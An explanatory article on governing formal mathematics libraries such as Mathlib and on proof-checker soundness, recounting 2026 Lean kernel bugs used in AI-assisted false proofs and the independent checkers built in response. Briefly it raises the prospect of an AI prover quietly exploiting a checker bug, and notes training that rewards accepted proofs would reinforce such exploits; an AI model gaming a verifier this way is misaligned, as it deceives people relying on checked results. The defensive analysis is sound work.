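# Governing and funding large formal libraries as shared verification infrastructure

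## What a formal library is and who depends on it

A formal library is a shared collection of mathematical definitions and theorems, written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of every proof. Other projects import it and build on it. The largest libraries run to millions of lines. Mathematicians use them to check new research, and engineers use them to prove properties of software. AI systems now also write proofs that build on them, often faster than anyone can read the results. All of this work depends on the library, so it matters who decides what goes in, who repairs it when something breaks, and who pays. Usually a small community, including many volunteers, does most of this.

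People write such libraries in a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs step by step as a person or an AI system enters them. Mizar, the oldest of the systems discussed here, was first presented at a Warsaw seminar on 14 November 1973, according to its home page. Isabelle appeared in 1986, and Coq followed a few years later. Coq's developers renamed it Rocq in 2025. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

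### From a line of code to a checked proof

Here is a complete, if trivial, piece of Lean.

```lean
import Mathlib

def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n

theorem twice_add (a b : ℕ) : twice (a + b) = twice a + twice b := by
  unfold twice
  exact add_add_add_comm a b a b
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The second command defines "twice n" as n + n for any natural number n. The theorem's statement, which runs from its name to ":=", is that doubling a sum gives the same result as doubling each part and adding. Everything after "by" is the proof. It replaces "twice" with its definition and then cites the Mathlib lemma that (a + b) + (c + d) always equals (a + c) + (b + d). Whoever wrote this proof did not prove that lemma and does not need to know how it was proved. Hales gives a more substantial example, in which a proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can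 cite it from the library.

Lean expands the proof a person writes into an object that spells out each inference. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped every dependency in the library and found that Lean inserts 74.2% of the links, which do not appear in the source code. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks that the expanded object proves exactly the stated theorem from the definitions and axioms in force. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from them, barring a soundness bug, which is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false.

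The kernel cannot check that "twice" is a good name for the function. If the author had typed n + n + n by mistake, the theorem would still be true, and the kernel would accept a slightly different proof of it. The kernel accepts whatever meaning a definition gives a word.

### Library, archive, package, one-off proof

Formal proofs need upkeep because a proof that compiled against last year's library can fail against this year's if somebody has renamed a lemma. A journal article from 1950 needs none, since its readers can translate the old notation themselves. The Archive of Formal Proofs, the main collection for Isabelle, resembles a journal in that it has referees, editors and citable entries. But its entries change all the time, which caused trouble when the editors tried to give each one a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use, because DOIs are for documents that never change.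 In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, Eberl, one of the editors, compares the collection to a data repository with the added promise that every entry works and will keep working.

A formal library also resembles a software package: it has versions, and people install it and declare that they depend on it. But a program relies on a package's behaviour, which may go wrong on an input nobody tried, while a proof relies on a lemma's statement, which the kernel has checked. A maintainer can therefore replace a lemma's proof with a shorter one without changing the meaning of any user's theorem. Changing a definition, however, changes the meaning of everything stated in terms of it. Li and colleagues found that 43.9% of the links in Mathlib arise only inside proofs and 8.1% only in statements, so a large share of the links could change without altering what any theorem claims.

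Some formal proofs are one-off projects, each organised around a single theorem. The best known is Flyspeck, led by Hales, which formally proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. *FormaTheoria* (2026) lists it at about 500,000 lines, eleven years and some 20 work-years. Such a project meets its goal when the kernel accepts the last line, and it tends to decay afterwards. Eberl writes that Isabelle developments outside the archive quickly succumb to "bit rot" unless a company or a big research group maintains them, and gives Jeremy Avigad's formal proof of the prime number theorem as a sad example. A much newer project faces the same risk. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a 126,367-line Lean formalization from quantum complexity theory, finished in June 2026. It is tied to version 4.31.0 of Lean and Mathlib, and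 Lean releases a new version every month.

### Why it counts as infrastructure

The jury that gave Mathlib a French open-science prize, Épijournal de Géométrie Algébrique's *Prix Demailly 2026*, called the library "an infrastructure". The word fits because any number of people can cite the same lemma without making it less available to others, and open licences let them do so free of charge. This makes the library close to a public good, and as is usual with public goods, those who benefit have little reason to pay.

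Files in a formal library also depend heavily on one another. Li and colleagues analysed a snapshot of Mathlib from 2 February 2026, when it held 308,129 declarations (named definitions, theorems and the like) in 7,563 files, with 8.4 million links between them. The longest chain of files, each importing the one before, was over 150 files long. The most heavily used items are basic. The fact that a thing equals itself has 69,580 direct citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top 100. Changing a basic file may therefore affect work by people who have never opened it.

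Few people maintain formal libraries. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, counted 650 contributors to Mathlib and 26 maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes, or one for every 25 contributors. Most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties, according to *Growing Mathlib* by Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025). Eight editors and one technical administrator look after the Isabelle archive and its 566 authors. For Rocq's Mathematical Components library, the release note *MathComp 2.5.0 released* credits 13 contributors. A new user adds almost no direct work for these people, but is one more person whose work a careless change can break.

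### The main libraries

Mathlib is the youngest of the four large collections and has grown the fastest. In the summer of 2017, Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, then at Carnegie Mellon University, took over code that had been part of Lean itself. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) reported growth from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in two years, excluding blank lines and comments, with 73 contributors. By the end of 2021 the repository held 745,259 lines, according to a more inclusive count in the Lean community's *2021* retrospective. Baanen and colleagues put the total at 1.9 million in August 2025, and Hales at 2.5 million in October 2026.

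Mizar's users began their library in 1989. It rests on two articles of axioms, and the Mizar verifier checks that every other article follows from them. *Size of Mizar/MML* (Artur, 2025), a mailing-list reply, includes Alex Nelson's rough count of the library's theorems from June 2025. A team at a joint research centre of Inria and Microsoft first developed the Mathematical Components library, which grew out of the formal proof of the Four Color Theorem.

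| Library | Began | Size, with date | Scope | Organising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean) | 2017 | Hales, October 2026: 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems, over 700 contributors | All kinds of mathematics, up to research level | One integrated library; maintainers approve every change |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | 2004 | Eberl, 2025: 5.3 million lines, 929 entries, 566 authors | Mathematics, logic, computer science, physics, tools | Separate entries with named authors; upkeep against the current Isabelle |
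| Mizar Mathematical Library | 1989 | Baanen and colleagues, August 2025: 3.7 million lines; Artur, June 2025: about 75,000 theorems | Mostly the fundamentals of introductory mathematics, some advanced results | Articles by individual authors, under central revision |
| Mathematical Components (Rocq) | Archived versions from 2008 | Baanen and colleagues, August 2025: 150,000 lines | Algebra, finite groups, basic data structures | Compact library with one shared design; other packages build on it |

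Line counts are a poor way to compare libraries across systems, because one language may need three lines where another needs one. Eberl makes the comparison but calls it comparing apples and oranges. About half the entries in the Isabelle archive concern particular algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues think Mizar's may be the larger library of mathematics proper. Ranking by coverage gives a different order. Freek Wiedijk keeps a well-known list of 100 theorems as targets for formalization, and Eberl's 2025 tally has 92 of them proved in Isabelle, 89 in HOL Light, 82 in Lean and 79 in Rocq.

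### One integrated library or many separate entries

The parts of an integrated library have to fit together. Mathlib aims to define each notion once, in general form, and to use that definition throughout the library. A calculation with natural numbers in Mathlib typically draws on facts about much more abstract structures, of which the natural numbers are one instance. Rothgang's reason for keeping a single library is that any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other.

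The drawback is that the library cannot take everything. *Sequencelib* (2026) began as an effort to add some textbook results on Sylvester's sequence, a fast-growing sequence of integers, to Mathlib. After talking with leading maintainers, its developers concluded that the material belonged elsewhere and started a separate library for integer sequences.

The Isabelle archive, by contrast, gives authors a good deal of freedom over their entries, and they can get write access to improve them as they see fit. Half of the entries have fewer than about 3,200 lines, and most entries are not used by any other. This arrangement works less well for material that several entries need. Eberl describes general facts about polynomials in several variables scattered over a chain of half a dozen entries, each importing another, though none of the entries is about such polynomials. He calls this bad, "but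 not bad enough for anyone to actually clean up the mess".

Besides the archive, Isabelle has its distribution, the download that every user gets. It holds about another 900,000 lines of mostly curated, general-purpose material, maintained by about 15 active maintainers. Basic complex analysis is in the distribution and the Riemann zeta function is in the archive, and material moves both ways. Mizar falls somewhere in between. Individual authors write its articles, but when someone generalises a result, the revision process may change older articles to match. Software also looks for equivalent theorems so that one of each pair can be removed.

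The Rocq community as a whole has neither arrangement. Eberl estimates that its packages together are much larger than the Isabelle archive, but they have no common home, duplicate one another and do not all work together. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) describes one such incompatibility. The researchers built on Coquelicot, a Rocq library for real analysis, and also wanted to use Mathematical Components and its analysis companion. They had to do without most of what those two libraries offer, because the libraries organise algebraic structures in a way that is similar to Coquelicot's but incompatible with it.

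The gap is even wider between proof assistants. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) deals with a HOL Light library of more than 20,000 theorems on real and complex analysis. HOL Light measures the length of a vector by the Euclidean norm, while the Rocq analysis library measures it by the largest coordinate. Both choices are sound, but a theorem that uses one can't be carried over to the other until somebody proves how the two are connected.

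Lean has recently acquired an archive in addition to its integrated library. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes 211 separately written projects that AI agents collect and keep working with a common version of Mathlib. In September 2026, the archive had 3.2 million lines and was already longer than Mathlib. Keeping every project working can require many repairs. When the agents moved the collection to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of the 191 projects it then contained failed to compile until repaired.

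### Who builds on them

A downstream project imports a library and can break when that library changes. *TheoremGraph* (2026) mapped 25 Lean libraries, and Mathlib contained 90.5% of their declarations. In the other 24, most dependencies were on Mathlib.

Research mathematics is the oldest use of formal libraries. In 2019 Sander Dahmen, Hölzl and Robert Lewis formalized a recent solution of the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, and contributed much of the linear algebra they needed to Mathlib. The same year Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture about Boolean functions. A group of Mathlib users formalized his proof within days, in fewer than 450 lines, because Mathlib already contained the linear algebra. Later projects include the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture and Kevin Buzzard's long effort on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of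 Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. In Rocq, the Mathematical Components library grew out of the Four Color proof, and the current version of that proof, *package coq-fourcolor* (2024), now depends on the library's algebra package.

Verified software projects are a smaller group of users, but errors in their software affect people who have never heard of proof assistants. SampCert, a framework for differential privacy (adding controlled noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person), has a correctness proof built on Mathlib. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends Vehicle, a tool for verifying systems that contain neural networks, so that it can use the real numbers and algebra of Mathematical Components. Its authors wrote a general tensor library for this and hope that Mathematical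 Components will eventually include it.

AI provers depend on Mathlib because developers train and test them on it, and because the provers import it when they write new proofs. For testing, researchers use benchmarks such as LeanDojo, which consists of proofs extracted from Mathlib and measures how well a model picks the lemmas that a proof needs. A model trained on last year's version of Mathlib has learned the names used then, so a renaming that a person would fix in a minute can cause the model to make errors in many places.

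Nobody has a full list of dependents. Eberl divides work in Isabelle into three parts. The visible part is the distribution and the archive, which the developers test whenever they change something. The "dark matter" is public projects kept elsewhere, such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4. The third part is private work at companies including Apple and Amazon Web Services, which the developers know little about. Maintainers of projects outside the visible part have to find out for themselves what a change has broken.

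## What it means for a proof to have been checked

All these projects, public and private, depend on their checker being sound, meaning free of bugs that would let it accept an invalid proof. To show that a checker is unsound, people usually get it to accept a proof of False, a statement that no consistent system can prove. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with a proof of False can "prove" every other statement, including the negation of any theorem in the library.

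### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to deserve belief. It has several layers, and a fault in any one of them can let a false theorem through.

The bottom layer is the logic, the rules for forming statements and drawing inferences. If these rules lead to a contradiction, even a perfect implementation of them is no help. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) recalls his earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals (infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist). Lean 4 then extended the logic, so the old proof no longer applies directly. Some assumption of this kind will always remain, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

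The kernel implements the rules. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers kept the kernel in C++ but added features to make it faster, such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types. Carneiro writes that some soundness bugs entered the kernel during this work.

The kernel is a program, so it relies on a compiler and on a runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs. A fault in either can make a flawless kernel give a wrong answer, and can also affect software verified in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports that fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library (feeding it many unusual inputs) revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The kernel also uses an outside library, GMP, for large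 integers. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because earlier versions have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases.

Authors can enlarge the trusted base by adding axioms. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. The command "native_decide" settles a statement by running compiled code and adds the answer as a further axiom. The theorem then depends on the compiler being right about that calculation. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can spot the addition.

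The last layer is the build process, which turns source files into compiled ones. Lean lets users write metaprograms, which are programs that construct definitions and proofs. Carneiro points out that metaprograms can bypass the kernel and add a theorem that the kernel has not checked. A successful build is therefore weak evidence if the author might be hostile. Loading the compiled files in a fresh process and sending every declaration through a kernel again addresses this problem. Even the official kernel is useful as an external checker here.

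If a mathematician makes an honest mistake, such as getting a sign wrong, the kernel will normally refuse the step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example from the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of them had any Lean code. The kernel does not protect against a wrong definition, which the next section covers.

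### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that had no visible gaps. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey had written independently in the programming language Rust.

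The disproof was wrong. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a patched release came out the same day. The bug had been public for three days by then, so most of the delay was in recognising and reporting it.

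The bug was in Lean's kernel, which left out one type check when it processed a nested inductive type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. De Moura stresses that the error was in the implementation and that the underlying theory was sound. Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads such code makes the missing check itself. Triggering it required a metaprogram that passed the declaration straight to the kernel.

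Nanoda did make this check, but the false proof got past it through an unrelated bug, a missing check on projections (the operation that reads one field of a record). Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda had a fix for it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had just become available.

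A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from it.

### The bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean developers attack the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) list twelve kernel changes. The developers classify five as fixes for soundness bugs, one as a fix for a possible soundness bug, and the rest as precautions or fixes for lesser faults. Two of the five soundness bugs could also fool comparator, Lean's tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

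The search for vulnerabilities continued, and on 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, about that search. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), he cites both postmortems as evidence that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean. The next release, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Selsam had reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. All three needed deliberately constructed input.

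Meanwhile, the security company Trail of Bits had found a different kind of bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the bug, which involved a low-level function that extracts part of a string. On one extreme input, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's logical definition, and that contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, and the false proof used native_decide, which adds an axiom that Lean lists when asked which axioms a proof uses. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

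The checkers did not all fail on the same bugs.

| Bug | Class | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof" | Kernel: missing type check | Old version fooled by a separate bug | Had the same bug |
| Stored answers to equality tests | Kernel: an answer could depend on earlier questions | Caught both known exploits | No result in the release notes |
| Test for whether something is a proposition | Kernel: failure to reject an unclear case | Accepted the false proof too | Believed to be free of the bug |
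| Overflowing memory counter | Runtime | Unaffected | Shares the runtime |
| String function | Compiled code disagreed with the definition | Can refuse the extra axiom | Not a checker bug |

The AI systems in these incidents were looking for bugs because people had asked them to. It would be more worrying if an agent told to prove a hard theorem quietly exploited a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports never having seen an agent do this unprompted, "only publicity stunts" made to look that way.

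### How much a second checker helps

Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that half of each checker's risk comes from code they share. A fault in that code fools both at once, which happens with probability 1/2,000. Faults in the code they don't share add another 1/2,000 × 1/2,000, or one in four million, which is negligible. Running the second checker has only halved the risk. In general, if p is each checker's chance of failure and s is the fraction of that chance due to shared code, the probability that both fail is approximately

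sp + ((1 − s)p)²

With p at one in 1,000 and s at 10%, the result is about one in 9,900, a hundred times worse than if the checkers were independent. Shared code remains the main problem until it accounts for less than about a thousandth of the risk. If one checker is a complete copy of the other, s is 1 and the second run adds nothing.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits what happened to lean4lean. Carneiro made the code closely mirror the C++ kernel so that a proof of lean4lean's correctness would also be strong evidence about the official kernel. The two even share the data structure that represents expressions. This resemblance makes lean4lean more worth verifying but less useful as an independent check. De Moura says that completing the verification of the part about inductive types would have exposed the Collatz bug.

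Separate authorship does not guarantee independence either. Nanoda's code was written separately from the official kernel's, yet both accepted the same false proof in the case of the proposition test.

The calculation also treats failures as accidents. An attacker can look for a bug in each checker and write one proof that exploits both, as the Collatz proof did. This works only when both checkers have a bug the attacker knows about at the same time. If each checker has such a bug one day in ten, independently of the other, both do on one day in a hundred. The second checker still helps, but this tenfold reduction is much smaller than the thousandfold reduction above. Prompt updates help by shortening the time in which a known bug can be exploited, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof.

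### More checkers, and verified ones

The Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, responded partly by encouraging more checkers. Anyone can submit a checker to the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs it on valid and invalid proofs, now including tests based on the Collatz exploit. According to the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones, and gave no verdict on the other two. It checked Mathlib in 16 minutes using four threads. By December 2026 the Arena had 36 checkers, according to Breitner. Tests like these mostly catch faults that somebody has already imagined, though, and Carneiro observed in 2024 that soundness bugs tend to occur where a developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

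The FRO also made rechecking easier. Since version 4.35.0, a user can type "lake check" to export a project's proofs and run them through the official kernel again in a sandbox. With the option "--paranoid", the command also runs four other checkers (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO aims to make external checking routine for every user.

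Con-leche was the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a completed consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner had started on 30 July with a different idea, a modified nanoda that would use set theory to justify each step it took. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. One piece of it became a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds Lean's complicated data types out of five basic ones and proves that they behave correctly. That tool later caught both exploits of the bug in the stored equality tests.

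The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. In other words, there is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. False is true in no structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The guarantee rests on some assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model is consistent.
- The official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. This looks circular, since that kernel is the one that had the bugs, but other checkers can examine the proof too. The Arena includes con-leche among its test cases, and nanoda accepts it in 84.5 seconds.
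- The compiler and runtime carry out con-leche's code faithfully.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the last assumption. Breitner used AI to produce the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are very unlikely to share the same fault, so de Moura recommends running both checkers.

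Verification did not make checking slower. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In 2024, lean4lean took 59 minutes on a single thread, and the official kernel took 45. The machines and library versions differ, so the instruction count is the fairer comparison. Because con-leche checks the whole library, Mathlib's theorems do not depend on any of the summer's kernel bugs. Projects several times Mathlib's size are still a problem for external checkers, which a later section discusses.

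In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the community used con-leche to check it. Few readers could follow such a proof line by line, so a checker that had itself been proved correct was especially useful.

### Paulson's objection and de Moura's reply

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz affair. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days after the fix, he criticizes the size of kernels like Lean's and the proof objects that external checkers read.

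Proof objects are the expanded proofs that Lean's kernel checks, and Lean stores one for every theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light don't need them because they follow a design Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. In that design, "theorem" is a protected data type in the programming language. Only the functions that implement the rules of inference can create a value of that type, so any theorem in the system must have come from them. Paulson compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. Lean did fail, and so did nanoda, a separate checker for its proof objects. He adds that proof objects caused the failure, since only systems that have them seem to need so much in the kernel.

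Paulson argues for small kernels by citing Bertrand Russell, who wrote that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". Isabelle's developers laboriously constructed recursive data types and functions from the handful of principles that set theory and simple type theory start with. They did this outside the kernel, where a programming mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has such data types built in. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

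The history of Lean supports Paulson on kernel size. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Carneiro explains that the translation was slow and did not cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, and the Collatz bug turned up there. Lean's developers are now moving partway towards Paulson's position. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, and lean-inductive-models automates a form of honest toil.

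Paulson's argument against external checkers has held up less well. He wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting a soundness error that got past a kernel. Within weeks, the independent checker nanoda had rejected several false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. But the people running those tests were looking for bugs and already knew the proofs were false. A stronger reply to Paulson would be a case in which a second checker exposed a false theorem that its users believed.

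De Moura's case for separate checking is mainly about hostile authors. After the Collatz bug, some users suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly or tamper with memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations by itself, in its own process. Proof objects make that possible because they can be sent from the author's machine to the checker's. In Milner's design, a theorem exists only inside the running program, so a user who wants to confirm a stranger's result has to run the stranger's proof script alongside the kernel and rely on the programming language to keep the two apart. This matters little to mathematicians checking their own work but much more to anyone who receives thousands of AI-written proofs.

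The two positions are compatible, since a small kernel could also check exported proofs. Con-leche suggests another option, keeping the rich logic and proving the checker correct. Paulson's favourite, Candle, relies on the same idea.

### Who has to upgrade

The developers wrote that the three bugs fixed in 4.34.0 matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for a project that only processes its own code. A mathematician who only compiles handwritten code therefore had little reason to hurry to upgrade. Upgrading was urgent for services that accept proofs from strangers, and for companies that train AI systems by rewarding them for accepted proofs, because training would reinforce any exploit a model happened to find. It was also urgent for readers of AI-written proofs. Xena advises them to run some tests before relying on such code, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically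 for many of the results OpenAI released in October.

The Lean FRO notified users through release notes, de Moura's blog, Lean's chat forum and social media. The notice for the July fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that the bug worked even against comparator and urged users who have to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. According to a June presentation by Lean (2026), more than 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean, and private projects add to that number. The FRO can publish a fix for all of them, but each project's maintainers have to notice it and install it.

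Many of these projects also depend on Mathlib and generally have to use the version of Lean that their copy of Mathlib was built for. Upgrading Lean therefore means upgrading Mathlib and repairing whatever breaks. The July release contained only the kernel fix, which made it easy to adopt. The August release combined further kernel fixes with a change in how Lean compares types, which, according to the release notes, is the change most likely to need attention when users move their code. The formal proof from quantum complexity theory is tied to a version of Lean that predates all of these fixes.

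Somebody can check whether such a project's proofs are sound without upgrading it, by exporting them and running a current external checker, provided the checker can still read the older version's files. The FRO plans to make separate checking standard, with a mode in which building a project skips the kernel and another command does all the checking. Mathlib has maintainers who can run that command after every kernel fix, but a finished one-off project may have nobody to do it.

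## Whether a formal statement says what people take it to say

A checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but it cannot confirm fidelity, the match between a formal statement, with its definitions, and what people take it to say. Fidelity is independent of soundness, because even a perfect checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction and adds that Lean cannot tell whether a statement is the intended one.

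### Statements that compile and mean something else

Kevin Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena includes a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. When a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be well-formed. Anyone who tried to prove it would immediately find the mistake.

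Mistakes that make a statement too easy are harder to notice, since the proof goes through. Many of them come from conventional values. A Lean function has to return something for every input of its type, so dividing a real number by zero gives 0, the logarithm of 0 is 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. These conventions are consistent, and they spare users from proving at every step that a divisor isn't zero. But they can change what a formula means. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, gives two examples that compile:

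- log(x/x) = 0 for every real number x. On paper the left side has no meaning when x is 0. In Lean, 0/0 is 0 and log 0 is 0, so the equation holds there too.
- 12^(1/7) = 1. Lean reads 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, and 12^0 is 1.

The same rounding caused an error in a project on the prime number theorem. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality that the AI system AlphaProof proved very quickly. The n^(3/2) in the Lean statement turned out to mean n^1, because Lean had rounded 3/2 down to 1. An AI coding assistant had translated the statement from the written version, and Tao attributes the error to not having reviewed the translation carefully enough.

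*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately makes an error of this kind. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. The altered version in effect replaces p + q = n with (p + q) − n = 0, where subtraction stops at zero. For n = 20, the primes 3 and 3 therefore work, because 6 − 20 gives 0. They work for every even number from 6 upwards, so the altered statement is trivial to prove. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

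### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that a result "was checked in Lean". They apply to any Lean code, but especially to AI-written code.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and every definition it depends on |
| 2. Does the code compile? | Build it, in a sandbox if an AI system wrote it |
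| 3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Look for gaps, extra axioms and anything that redefines the statement |
| 4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Run external checkers |

Software can mostly answer the last three questions, though it may need a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A successful build can also mislead if it leaves out the file with the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that the file is included.

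The first question can be answered only by reading, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how different its answer can be from the others. The site, whose text is written by AI models, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, after two files that no longer compiled under the newest Lean were repaired. But thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and the AI agents that did the reading flagged twenty more for later attention. In most of those twenty cases, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition stood for.

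Learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, describe a practice game in which they asked a language model for two Lean translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and then tried to identify the incorrect one.

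Some mismatches are easy to find. About 290 of the theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were unfinished.

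The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder case. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, from which mathematicians build every other finite group. The list consists of some infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

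Buzzard's first question is about statements, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also examine proofs. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, they argue that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. If so, the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written one is correct, though it still shows that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is faithful. The mismatch therefore matters to a referee of the written paper but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

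Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop). This means no program can translate every possible text faithfully, but it does not prevent people from settling what a particular theorem means, for instance by asking its author.

### How often careful people get statements wrong

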